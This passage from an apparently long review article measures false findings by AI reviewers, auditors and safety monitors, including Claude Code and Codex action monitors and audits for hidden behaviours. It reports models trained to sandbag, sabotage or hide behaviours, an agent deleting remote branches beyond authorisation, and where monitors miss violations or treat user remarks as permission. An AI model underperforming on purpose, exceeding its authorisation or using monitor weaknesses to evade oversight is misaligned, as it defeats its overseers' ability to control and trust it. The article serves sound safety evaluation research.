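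A prompt can improve the catch rate and still make the findings less reliable. On the astrophysics papers, Claude Opus caught 36.7% of the planted errors with the one-sentence prompt and 52.5% with the checklist, but its false share rose from 1.0% to 19.3%. The full instructions produced about the same catch rate as the checklist, 53.3%, with a false share of 5.2%. In machine learning, however, the full instructions gave Claude and Gemini a slightly higher false share than the checklist did, so the results don't establish that a reviewer needs to know how to look for errors as well as which errors to look for.

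Much of this variation comes from mathematics. Across the leading systems, the checks rejected 30% of mathematical findings in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general findings. Half of all the false findings in both fields were mathematical. With the one-sentence prompt, models raised hardly any findings about equations or numbers, which partly explains their low shares of false findings. Prompting a model to check equations will uncover more real errors in them, but this is also where its claims are least reliable.

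#### A share of findings and a share of papers

The share of papers that receive a false finding can be higher than the share of findings that are false. Skepthical raised 106 findings on the 15 unaltered astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and three of them (3%) were false. If each of the three was about a different paper, 20% of the papers received a false finding.

The number of affected papers depends on how many findings each one gets. If a reviewer raises *k* findings on a paper and each is false with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the paper receives at least one false finding is

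1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

For Skepthical in astrophysics, with *p* = 0.028 and *k* = 7, this gives about 18%. For GPT-5.5 in machine learning, it gives about 47% with the full instructions and 57% with the one-sentence prompt. The second estimate is higher, despite a lower share of false findings, because the one-sentence prompt produced almost twice as many findings. False findings may cluster in a few difficult papers, which would make all these estimates too high.

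#### How far to trust the judges

The judges were much better at recognising planted errors than at deciding whether other findings were true. The correlation between any two judges' votes was at least 0.90 when they compared a review with the list of planted errors, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when they voted on general findings about unaltered copies, for which there was no answer key. A member of the team checked the panel's decisions about planted errors on one paper and agreed with 127 of 132, but no person checked the verdicts on false findings.

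The team also used Skepthical's own mathematics module to judge the mathematical findings. If that module misreads an equation, it may report a false error during the review and then confirm it during the judging, which could make Skepthical look better than its competitors. The module could also have rejected some mathematical findings that were right. The 67% figure therefore deserves particular caution.

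The first step of the judging also removed claims that were tentative or open to interpretation. A comment such as "the authors may want to check equation 4" might therefore not be counted, even if the equation was correct. The percentages of false claims cover only firm claims, so a reader who also follows up the hesitant ones could waste more time than those percentages indicate.

### Invalid criticisms of conference papers

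*PRISM* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared human reviews of 600 machine-learning papers with reviews from five automated systems. The papers had no planted errors, and none had been certified as sound. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each paper and labelled every criticism valid or invalid. A criticism was invalid if the reviewer had made it up, misread the paper or asked for something unreasonable, so not every invalid criticism reported a flaw that didn't exist.

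The share of invalid criticisms was about 3.6% for a system called Reviewer2 and about 16.2% for another, CycleReviewer. Phan and colleagues call both figures lower bounds because the judge seldom rejected a criticism, especially a generic one such as "The experiments could cover more datasets", which could apply to almost any paper and is hard to refute.

Twenty experienced researchers re-scored a sample covering 30 papers and agreed with the judge about validity 76.8% of the time. Their 23.2% disagreement rate is higher than the share of criticisms the judge called invalid for any system. The gap between 3.6% and 16.2% is wide enough to suggest a real difference between the two systems, but neither number is precise.

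In one case study, Reviewer2 wrote that a paper on a new training method did not adequately explain how much computation the method required. The paper reported training times of 4,292 seconds for the method and 5,443 seconds for a standard alternative. Reviewer2 also wrote that the paper lacked visual examples, although it contained several. False claims that something is missing are common enough to check for separately, and the check is easy because a reader can refute such a claim by finding the passage.

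Reviewer2 had the highest recall of serious flaws, 64% compared with 31% for human reviews, as well as its low share of invalid criticisms. If its recall and invalid share are both accurate, a reviewer can find many more real flaws without reporting many more false ones, which the CriticGPT results of 2024 gave little reason to expect. One reason for doubt is that the list of known flaws for each paper came from the reviews themselves, so a system that raises many criticisms also supplies much of the list used to score it. Another is that the judge was lenient towards generic criticisms, which helps whichever reviewer writes the most of them.

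### Prediction models with nothing planted

When the work under review is a statistical model, a program can check whether a reported feature is present. Liu and Yang (2026) used this to test GPT-6 Astra as a reviewer in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*.

Researchers trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare over six months, using records from a large clinical trial. They then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for a particular group of patients, one reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and one had a sudden jump in risk at an arbitrary point, such as a blood pressure of 160. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, without knowing which were flawed. It could only submit descriptions of imaginary patients and read the predictions, without seeing the formulas or any patient records.

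The prompt asked for a list of the model's problems and named the three kinds to report. It defined a problem as something "a careful clinical reviewer would want corrected" and said the list could be empty.

GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits of the flawed copies and listed it first in 68. The median length of those 69 lists was four, so at least half of them included three or more problems besides the planted one.

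The reviewer reported at least one problem in 21 of 24 audits of the eight unflawed models. Its lists averaged 17.3 problems, compared with 10.0 for the flawed copies. Model type can't explain this difference, because every unflawed model had exactly three flawed copies of the same type. The reviewer may search for smaller irregularities when it finds no large one, but Liu and Yang did not test that explanation.

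#### Small problems and absent ones

Whether those long lists were false depends on how large an effect must be to count as a problem. Liu and Yang decided in advance that a reported jump or group difference must change the model's output by at least 0.25 on the log-odds scale, which multiplies the odds of a bad outcome by about 1.28. The planted jumps and group differences were 1.0 on the same scale, a factor of 2.7. Of the 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check, while Liu and Yang had expected no more than 10% to fail.

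They then looked at why the 655 reports had failed:

| Result of the second look | Reports | Share of all checkable reports |
|---|---|---|
| Present, but below the size limit | 412 | 38% |
| True for at least 5% of patients, but not on average | 79 | 7% |
| Not found in the model | 164 | 15% |

Nearly all the small problems were jumps in models built from decision trees, whose predictions move in steps by design. Half of these jumps changed the odds by less than about 16%, so reports of them are true but of little use. The false share is 15% if it includes only problems that the program couldn't find, and closer to 60% if it also includes those too small to matter. Liu and Yang set the boundaries of these groups after seeing the results, so the exact split is less reliable than the overall failure rate.

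The results also varied with the kind of claim. The program failed to find 9% of the reported jumps, 33% of the reported group differences, and 55% of the reported wrong-direction risk factors that it could check. The reviewer can measure a jump directly by changing one input. To say that a risk factor works in the wrong direction, the reviewer must combine its measurements with medical knowledge and generalise from the imaginary patients it happened to try.

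The order of the list is useful only if there is a flaw to find. On the flawed copies, the first item was almost always the planted flaw. On the unflawed models, the first item passed the check in 6 of 24 audits, and in 11 the flaw it described could not be found. A hospital that receives one such list doesn't know whether its model is flawed, so it would have to test even the first item.

The number of reported problems also varied widely with the type of model under review. Across all audits, GPT-6 Astra reported an average of 1.5 problems in the simplest models, which used smooth curves, and 22.5 in one of the tree-based types. The results show that allowing a strong model to return an empty list is not enough to make it do so, but they come from one reviewer and eight unflawed models trained on one trial, so they can't show how other reviewers would behave.

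### Objections to valid questions

In all the tests so far, the model was asked to look for problems. In *MMPCBench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often models object when nobody has asked for criticism. They gave models exam-style questions with images. Some questions had a planted defect that made them unanswerable, such as a missing image or a contradiction between the text and the picture. A good response would point out the defect, but reporting one in a valid question was a false alarm.

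The valid questions came from existing benchmarks, but Li and colleagues did not assume that they were sound. They kept a question only if two validators both judged it valid, which left 639 questions, each paired with a defective version. Seven models have results on both:

| Model | Defective questions caught | Valid questions wrongly challenged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 25.2% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38.3% | 1.3% |
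| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.3% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 58.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | 55.7% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 52.6% | 21.8% |

The four proprietary models almost never challenged a valid question. The three open-weight Qwen models caught more defects but wrongly challenged about one valid question in five. They usually still answered the questions they wrongly challenged, and no model outright refused to answer more than one of the 639 valid questions.

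These low rates may not hold when the same models act as reviewers, because a model answering a question may notice a problem and not mention it. In a separate comparison of five models with visible reasoning, the reasoning identified the defect in 47% of defective questions on average, but the final answer mentioned it in only 28%. Asking for a review might bring out more of these unstated objections, including mistaken ones. The filter may also have removed valid questions that were difficult or oddly worded, which are the most likely to draw false alarms.

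The test used equal numbers of valid and defective questions, and 76% of the largest Qwen model's objections were justified. If only 50 of 1,000 questions were defective, the model would, at the same rates, correctly challenge about 29 of them and wrongly challenge about 179 valid ones, so 86% of its objections would be false. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wrongly challenged fewer than 2% of valid questions, would raise about 20 justified objections and 15 false ones, so more than two in five of its objections would be false.

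## Testing monitors on transcripts with no violation

A monitor reviews another model's conduct, so a false finding accuses that model of a violation it did not commit. Depending on how a developer uses the monitor, this may block a harmless command, interrupt a user or start an investigation.

### What a monitor reads and returns

A typical monitor reads an agent's task and a transcript of what the agent did, including its messages, any visible reasoning, commands and their results. It returns a verdict, sometimes with a category, a severity and quotations. Some monitors run before each action and can block it, while others read finished transcripts and alert staff.

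Developers may show a monitor only part of the transcript. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The monitor reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands before deciding whether to allow an action. When Anthropic tried a version that read only the commands, it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, because their requests weren't in its input.

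### Why a violation is harder to label than a bug

A developer can often confirm a bug by running the program on one input, but whether a command is a violation depends on what the user allowed, which users seldom spell out. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work in a code project), and the agent issued a command to delete branches on the remote server. This was a violation if the user meant only the copies on their own computer, but not if they meant all of them, and the transcript would look the same either way. Anthropic's monitor treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised, so a team with a looser rule would count some of the same blocks as false alarms.

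Automatic labels can also be wrong. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) examined detectors that label agent transcripts, for instance by marking whether the agent verified a result. Such a detector may count a repetitive loop as verification. A monitor that reported the missing check would be right, but a test based on the detector's label would score the report as a false alarm.

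Yang and colleagues tried to avoid these ambiguities with their matched pairs. The pairs fall into three categories, each with its own criterion for which version is misbehaving and which is benign.

| Category | Samples | Misbehaving version | Benign version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and permission violations | 1,172 | A harmful answer or insecure code | The answer human raters preferred, or secure code for the same task |
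| Sycophancy and bias | 962 | A model switches to a wrong answer after a misleading hint | The same model answers correctly without the hint |
| Specification gaming | 876 | A response exploits a loophole in how the task rewards success | A response does the task as intended |

The sycophancy labels are the most reliable, because each question has a known answer. For specification gaming, two PhD students reviewed the responses. The labels on answers to harmful questions are less reliable, because they come from human raters who compared two answers, and the better one may still be harmful. Some alarms on "benign" answers may therefore be correct, and finding out how many would require a label audit like Farrag's.

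### Twenty-two monitors on matched transcripts

Yang and colleagues tested 12 proprietary and 10 open-weight models on all 3,010 samples. Models that missed less misbehaviour tended to raise more false alarms, with a correlation of −0.54 between the two rates. (A correlation of −1 would be a perfect trade-off, and 0 would be no linear relationship.)

Squaring this correlation gives 0.29, so one error rate accounts for less than a third of the variation in the other. GLM-4.7 and Grok-4-Fast kept both rates fairly low, while many models did worse on both than some other model in the test. A team can therefore reduce false alarms by switching models, without necessarily missing more violations. The models tested are old by the standards of late 2026, so their exact rates are weak evidence about current monitors.

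#### Asking for evidence

The simpler of the two main prompts described the monitor as "a rigorous safety auditor" and asked only whether it had detected misbehaviour. The evidence prompt also required a category, a severity and exact quotations for anything the monitor reported. In a smaller follow-up, Yang and colleagues added a few labelled examples to the simpler prompt. The table gives the false-alarm rate, then the miss rate, for the four monitors with detailed results.

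| Monitor | Verdict only | With quoted evidence | With labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 32% / 36% | 50% / 25% | 48% / 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% / 17% | 53% / 13% | 35% / 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% / 15% | 58% / 7% | 46% / 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 39% / 30% | 36% / 20% | 29% / 30% |

Requiring evidence reduced misses for all four monitors but raised false alarms for three of them, by 12 to 22 points. For those three, the extra false alarms outweighed the extra catches. Gemini's *J*, its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, fell from 0.49 to 0.35. The fourth, Qwen3-14B, improved on both measures.

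The evidence prompt, which required quotations, sharply increased false alarms on safety and permission violations across all the models, even though it included the instruction "If evidence is insufficient, mark no misbehavior." Yang and colleagues suggest that a monitor which has to quote something overinterprets whatever it can quote. For example, if a user asks how to make a poison, and the agent refuses and explains why poisons are dangerous, the transcript is full of alarming phrases although the agent behaved well. Such phrases are common in the safety and permission categories. False alarms stayed low for sycophancy, where there is often no single passage to quote.

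This explanation fits the four monitors in the table less well. Their false-alarm rates rose by an average of 13 percentage points for safety violations, 12 for specification gaming and 10 for sycophancy. Much of the sycophancy increase came from GPT-4o-mini, whose rate rose from 25% to 55%. The evidence prompt also included an instruction to look for "misbehavior-driven features" that could reduce safety or reliability, a broader target than misbehaviour itself. That wording may have caused some of the increase, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the quotations.

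Labelled examples lowered Qwen3-14B's false-alarm rate from 39% to 29% and left its miss rate at 30%. With DeepSeek-V3, they reduced false alarms but increased misses.

#### Training on one kind of misbehaviour

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on all or part of a separate collection of 153,581 samples. When they trained it only on sycophancy in question answering, it missed little misbehaviour in almost every category. But it also flagged 64% to 93% of the benign transcripts, depending on the category, so it had mostly learned to report misbehaviour whether or not there was any.

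The same training had a milder effect on the larger Qwen3-8B. Its false-alarm rates rose in all six test categories, from a range of 5% to 47% before training to a range of 18% to 79% afterwards. The training data may have contributed to this because, unlike the test set, it did not include a benign counterpart for every misbehaving sample. Yang and colleagues did not test whether better-balanced data would prevent the false alarms.

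Training on insecure code had the opposite effect on monitoring for specification gaming. The 8B model flagged only 1% of benign transcripts from gaming tasks in code, but it missed 90% of the misbehaving ones. A developer who tested this monitor only on benign transcripts would think it worked well.

### An auditor that reads other agents' reports

The monitors in that benchmark read an agent's work directly, while Arslan studied an auditor that reads other agents' reports. This arrangement is common when agents from several companies handle different parts of a job and no one has the full record.

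In the experiment, six agents managed successive steps of an imaginary supply chain, from certifying raw materials to receiving goods at a shop. Each agent read the documents for its step and filed a report. An agent that raised an alarm also reported the type of problem, the step where it thought the problem had begun, and the evidence. A program planted a defect at one of the first five steps, either by making a quantity contradict earlier figures or by removing a required record. Each of the 480 cases also had a matching version without the defect.

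The agents never saw each other's reports, so one agent's mistaken suspicion could reach only the auditor. Arslan designed the experiment to test whether shared responsibility makes agents less likely to raise useful alarms as more companies join the chain, and found no support for this. The study of false accusations was exploratory.

The auditor, a mid-sized Qwen3 model, read the six reports and the initial documents. Its prompt said that there might be no defect and that reporting none was a correct answer. The table shows how often it blamed someone, with a separate column for each model that played the agents.

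| Type of case | GPT-4.1 mini agents | Claude Haiku 4.5 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, and every agent was silent | 0% | 0% |
| Clean, but an agent raised a false alarm | 34.4% | 62.6% |
| Defective | 40.5% | 40.4% |

The zeros in the top row cover 7,996 cases across both sets of agents. The auditor rejected about two thirds of the false alarms from the GPT agents. With the Claude agents, it was more likely to blame someone after a false alarm than when there was a real defect, although this result comes from only 281 false-alarm cases.

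#### Whether the role alone produces accusations

The zero counts against the idea that a model will accuse someone just because its job is to audit, but it has two possible explanations. The auditor may have examined the documents and found them in order, or it may have reported nothing simply because no agent had raised an alarm. An auditor that relied on the agents' alarms would never start a false accusation, but it would also miss any fault they all overlooked. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know how often the auditor caught a defect that all six agents had missed. Arslan reports the defective cases as one group, which doesn't give that rate.

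The zero also depends on the neutral prompt. In an earlier run, the prompt stated that someone had introduced a defect. On clean cases where every agent was silent, the auditor accepted this false statement 62.3% of the time with one set of agents and 83.3% with the other. Arslan treats these answers as compliance with the prompt and excludes them from the count of invented faults. The distinction matters little to someone who has to act on the auditor's report, because the reported defect does not exist in either case.

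False-alarm rates were high in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues but zero in Arslan's silent clean cases, although Yang's simpler prompt also did not say that misbehaviour had occurred. The transcripts were very different. In the benchmark, a benign answer might follow a request that offers a bonus for cutting corners (the gaming category) or a harmful question (the safety category), while nobody in the transcripts of Arslan's silent clean cases raised an alarm. Monitors may tend to become suspicious because of the material they read, which would explain both results, but this is a guess because the two studies used different models, prompts and tasks.

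#### Deleting the suspected step

Arslan then tested how the agents' suspicions affected the auditor's answers, using only defective cases. The auditor had to name the step where the defect had entered. Each alarm contained a field in the form "Suspected origin: step N." The auditor read the full reports in one version of the test and the same reports without that field in the other. In the table, "wrong" means that no agent had suggested the true step.

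| Agents | Their suggestion | Auditor correct with the field | Auditor correct without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | Wrong | 4.1% | 45.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | Correct | 70.5% | 55.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Wrong | 8.7% | 35.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Correct | 80.6% | 71.6% |

A random choice among the five possible steps would be correct 20% of the time. When the agents were wrong, the auditor did worse than that because it followed them to the wrong step. Deleting the field let it consider other steps. When the agents were right, the field was useful, and deleting it made the auditor less accurate.

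The overall effect therefore depends on how often the agents are wrong. If *w* is the share of cases with a wrong suggestion, the average change in accuracy with the GPT agents, in percentage points, is

41.2*w* − 14.7(1 − *w*)

Deleting the field raises the auditor's overall accuracy when *w*, the share of cases in which the agents are wrong, is above about 26% for the GPT agents or about 25% for the Claude agents. The GPT agents were wrong in 59.5% of cases, and deleting the field raised overall accuracy from 26.0% to 35.5%. The Claude agents were wrong in about 27% of cases, close to the threshold, and overall accuracy barely changed, from 63.2% to 63.5%.

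Stronger auditors had the same weakness. When the agents' suggestions were wrong, deleting the field improved GPT-5's accuracy by 8.5 and 23.1 points with the two sets of agents, and Claude Sonnet 5's by 30.5 and 39.0. Arslan repeated the test in an imaginary software company's delivery process, where the gains were larger, at 47.7 and 61.1 points. Deleting the field there did not clearly reduce accuracy when the suggestions were right, apparently because the rest of the record was enough to locate the fault.

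A team building such an auditor can keep observations and conclusions in separate fields and withhold the conclusions if they have been unreliable in past cases. Giving the auditor the original documents may work even better. In the cases where the GPT agents were wrong, the auditor scored 4.1% from their reports and 60.3% from the documents. The deletion test used only defective cases, so it doesn't measure how many false accusations in clean cases either change would prevent.

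### Audits in which every target has something to find

Some auditors question a model instead of reading a transcript. To test such auditors, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor, an agent running Claude Haiku 4.5, used various tools to question a model and then made ten predictions about its hidden behaviour.

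The auditor succeeded if any of the ten predictions matched the hidden behaviour, so it could make nine wrong accusations without penalty. The best tool raised the auditor's success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%, but every target had a hidden behaviour, so this result can't show whether the auditor would report one in a model that had none.

There is some reason to think an auditor might report misbehaviour in a model that has none planted. One tool altered models' internal activity to make them more honest, but the altered models often confessed to misbehaviour they did not have. The auditor wasted time investigating these confessions, and its success rate fell to 22.3%. Sheshadri and colleagues note that the original model also had quirks of its own, which an auditor might report. Such a report could be true even though it didn't match the planted behaviour, so anyone using the original model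 as a clean target would have to check each finding.

A few audits have included benign targets. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, asked a team of human auditors to find models that deliberately underperformed on tests. The final game had two such models and three benign ones. In its first phase, the auditors could read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They flagged all three benign models and missed one of the two underperforming models.

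Another team had trained the benign models to behave oddly, for example by overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors. In an easier trial game, where less effort went into misleading them, the auditors flagged none of the benign models. The result shows how easily auditors can mistake odd behaviour for a sign of wrongdoing, but three benign models are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the auditors were people using software, not language models working alone.

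Intelligibberish's *Anthropic Proves It Can Catch AI Saboteurs* (2026), a blog report, describes a similar audit of three models trained to commit sabotage and two benign ones. The benign models received some false flags, but the combined human and automated audit did not classify either as a threat. Such tests would be more useful for evaluating an automated auditor if they included more ordinary models and a score that penalises each false accusation.

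### False-alarm figures from deployed monitors

Developers have published some figures from monitoring their own agents at work. These rates are far lower than those in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, partly because everyday programming contains less suspicious material than transcripts built to test a monitor.

Anthropic tested its Claude Code monitor on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees. The monitor first makes a quick yes-or-no check under an instruction to "err on the side of blocking". If the result is to block, it runs a second check on the same text with careful reasoning. The false-alarm rate on benign actions was 8.5% for the quick check alone and 0.4% for the full process.

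It also let more violations through. On 52 real actions that exceeded what users had authorised, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor identified the danger but misclassified something the user had said as permission. The low false-alarm rate is therefore partly due to the monitor's leniency.

A rate of 0.4% per action can still affect many sessions. If the monitor checks 100 actions in a session and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about 33%. The consequences are usually small, because the agent receives the reason for the block and can try another approach. The monitor stops the agent only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total.

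Anthropic's later figures mostly cover what the monitor catches. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission requests. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands and the monitor blocked 89%. Anthropic gave no new false-alarm rate with these results. As evidence that the monitor was useful, it reported that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses the monitor, included a block, but it did not separate correct blocks from mistaken ones.

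OpenAI has a similar monitor for its Codex programming agent. Codex can work freely inside a restricted area of the computer, and the monitor reviews requests to act outside it. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that the monitor approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that human users had also approved. If all those requests were harmless, the false-alarm rate was 0.9%.

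But a user's approval is weak evidence that a request is harmless. The testers in Anthropic's study approved more than 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. Some of the requests that OpenAI's monitor rejected may have been harmful, in which case the actual false-alarm rate is lower than 0.9%.

The rejection rate also depends on which actions are counted. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from Trębacz and colleagues, 9,280 stayed inside the restricted area and needed no review. The monitor rejected 7 of the other 720, which is about 1% of the actions it reviewed and 0.07% of all actions.

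Published figures for monitors that read transcripts after the work is finished are harder to interpret. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that OpenAI had monitored tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months. About 1,000 triggered alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real session triggered the highest level. Even if every moderate alert had been false, the rate would be below one per 10,000 sessions. This rate excludes less severe alerts, and a low number of alerts could mean that the monitor missed violations.

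In an even larger search, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts for models that had reached the open internet during tests. It flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Many of the flagged transcripts were probably harmless, since the first pass only had to narrow the search, but the published totals do not show how many.

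GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* found that only Anthropic and OpenAI had published information about this kind of monitoring. It recommends that companies report what fraction of model outputs they monitor and how many planted attack transcripts reach a human reviewer. To calculate a false-alarm rate, a company would also need to run known benign transcripts through the same process and count how many reach a reviewer. The share of alerts that are false would still depend on how rare real violations are, and the reviewer's workload would depend on how the company ranks the alerts.

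## Why a request for review produces false findings, and what wording and answer format change

Models in all four reviewing roles report flaws that don't exist, but their false-alarm rates range from under 1% to over 50%. At least five explanations are plausible, and they suggest different remedies. A developer can reword a request that leads to false findings, but that won't help much if the model can't follow the work it is reviewing.

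### Five explanations and what they predict

| Explanation | How it would produce false findings | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposition | The request takes a flaw for granted, and the model goes along with it. | The same model flags fewer clean items when the wording leaves the question open. |
| Training data | Written reviews mostly record problems, and the model imitates them. | False findings appear even with neutral wording, and before any training on human preferences. |
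| Rewards | Human raters or automatic rewards favoured fuller critiques. | Training on those rewards makes a model report more flaws, both real and false. |
| Early commitment | The answer format demands a verdict before any reasoning. | Putting the reasoning first reduces errors, mainly in models that don't reason before they answer. |
| Inability | The model can't tell whether the work is right. | False alarms rise with the difficulty of the work and fall with the ability of the model. |

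Being unable to tell clean work from flawed work can't fully explain why a reviewer reports false flaws, because it could just as easily pass everything. Something else must bias its guesses towards reporting a flaw, so several of these explanations may be true together.

A reviewer's tendency to flag is different from its ability to tell good work from bad. Suppose a reviewer flags 60% of flawed items and 40% of clean ones. Its catch rate minus its false-alarm rate, *J*, is 0.20. If a sterner prompt raises the two rates to 80% and 60%, the reviewer flags more often, but *J* is still 0.20. If a different answer format instead changes the original rates to 80% and 20%, *J* rises to 0.60 because the reviewer is better at telling flawed items from clean ones.

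Little direct evidence shows whether training data causes false findings. A good test would train two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary reviews and one on reviews that often approve the work, and compare their false alarms. The evidence about rewards is also indirect. McAleese and colleagues found that models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones, so a reward for catching bugs could encourage both. Experiments on wording, answer format and ability are more common.

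### What "find the bug" takes for granted

In linguistics, a presupposition is an assumption built into a sentence. A standard test is to negate the sentence or turn it into a question and see whether the assumption remains. "You didn't find the bug" and "Did you find the bug?" both presuppose that there is a bug. "Is there a bug?" does not, so "no" is a complete answer.

Someone who is told to find the bug but thinks there isn't one has to reject the premise of the request before answering. People rarely do this in ordinary conversation. If a colleague mentions her sister, we accept that she has one, a habit that the philosopher David Lewis called accommodation. A model with the same habit would assume the bug exists and report the most suspicious thing it could find.

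Some test prompts state outright that the code has a flaw. *An Empirical Evaluation of Locally Deployed LLMs for Bug Detection* (2026) used a prompt that introduces a function with the words "It contains a bug. Find the bug and explain how to fix it." Every function in that test did contain a bug, and the wording prevented models from scoring well by always answering that the code was fine. A developer who copied the prompt into a real review tool would be telling the model that every clean function has a bug.

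Other requests only suggest that there is a flaw. "Identify potential violations" doesn't presuppose any, since a potential violation may turn out to be harmless, but it suggests that some are likely. A job title such as "rigorous safety auditor" suggests this more weakly. Some prompts suggest that there are errors but also allow for none. One in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to identify all distinct errors in a solution and not to stop after the first, but to reply "No errors!" if the solution is completely correct.

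### Experiments that change the wording

Models often accept a false premise stated in the prompt. Han, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Creativity or Brute Force?*, took 14 hard puzzles that OpenAI's o3 had solved wrongly. They asked several models to correct the human solution, which was right, using o3's wrong solution as the reference. The models agreed more than 60% of the time that the right solution was wrong, and very rarely defended it. The sample is small, and the models were also given a wrong solution, so the wording was not the only thing misleading them. Arslan's auditor accepted a false statement about a defect at similar rates without being given a wrong reference.

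Telling a model that the work is sound can make it miss real flaws instead of reporting false ones. *Mitigating LLM Sycophancy in Code Smell Detection Using Evidence-Guided Reasoning Prompts* (2026) tested two models on code smells, which are signs of poor design. When the prompt stated that the code had already passed an automatic check, both models went along with it, and they caught no instances of some smells. Going along with a premise therefore produces false findings only when the premise is that something is wrong.

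Claims of failure may sway judges more than claims of success, though. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) tested models that judge whether an agent completed its task. It took items that a judge had assessed correctly, added a claim that contradicted the verdict, and counted how often the judge switched to the wrong answer. On four of five datasets, claims that the agent had failed overturned a larger share of correct verdicts (28% to 61%) than claims that it had succeeded (5% to 34%). On the fifth, where passes dominated, claims of failure overturned 21% and claims of success 36%.

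#### Verifying compliance or identifying violations

All these prompts contain a claim about the work. Testing whether the request itself matters requires an experiment that changes only the task and keeps the code the same. The closest is *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, in which Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 435 vulnerable C or C++ functions and a benign counterpart of each. One prompt asked the model to "verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines", and the other to "identify potential violations of secure coding guidelines". Under both, the model had the role of a security reviewer and returned a verdict of safe or vulnerable.

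The table shows how many percentage points higher each rate was when the prompt asked for violations.

| Reviewer | Rise in catch rate | Rise in false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0 | 10.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 22.0 | 19.7 |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 26.0 | 15.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5 | 13.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
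| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.6 | 7.6 |
| Mean | 19.6 | 18.3 |

The wording changed the false-alarm rate of every model, as the presupposition explanation predicts. But the catch rate rose by almost the same amount, so *J* increased by only about 0.01 on average. The models became more likely to call code vulnerable but hardly better at recognising when it was. For the three proprietary models at the bottom of the table, the false-alarm rate rose more than the catch rate.

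The experiment also had a neutral prompt, which asked whether the code was safe or vulnerable. Compared with this prompt, asking for violations raised the mean catch rate by 16 points, while asking for verification lowered it by less than 4. For seven of the eight models, asking for violations raised false alarms over the neutral prompt by more than it raised catches.

Shahriar and colleagues point out that verifying compliance and identifying violations are different tasks. A function can break a coding guideline without being open to attack, so a model asked for potential violations may have been answering a broader question when it marked benign code as vulnerable. Some of the increase in false findings may come from that difference in meaning. Comparing "find the bug" with "is there a bug?" would better isolate the effect of wording.

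Another pair of prompts avoided this problem by asking the same question and changing only the sentence before it. In one version, that sentence was a warning that a missed vulnerability could cause a security breach. In the other, it was a statement that recognising safe code avoids delays from false alarms. With the warning, the average catch rate stayed within a quarter of a point of the neutral prompt's, but the statement about delays lowered it by 25 points. The false-alarm rate averaged 26 points lower with the statement about delays than with the warning. Telling a reviewer that false alarms cause delays therefore does reduce them, but in this test it lowered the catch rate by about as much.

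#### Flaws invented to fit a verdict

On this set, about half of the functions that the models flagged were vulnerable, whatever the prompt. Half of all the functions were vulnerable, so a reviewer flagging at random would do about as well. This fits the inability explanation. It may also be why the wording had such a large effect, since a reviewer that can't decide from the code has to rely on something else, such as the wording of the prompt.

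When context pushes such a reviewer towards calling code vulnerable, it may make up the reason. Shahriar and colleagues also varied the description of the code's author. GPT-5.2 passed nine vulnerable functions both under the neutral prompt and when the prompt named a junior developer as the author, but it flagged all nine when the prompt credited a principal security engineer. It identified the real vulnerability in two of them, was partly right about two more, and gave a clearly wrong explanation for the other five. One function could crash when an input contained duplicate names, but GPT-5.2 reported a dangling pointer (a reference to memory that is no longer valid) that the code did not contain.

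#### Strict and lenient personas

The persona in a prompt can also matter, although it may barely affect good reviewers. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) had small models mark answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning as correct or incorrect. It then told several of the models to act as a strict judge, a lenient judge or one of four other characters.

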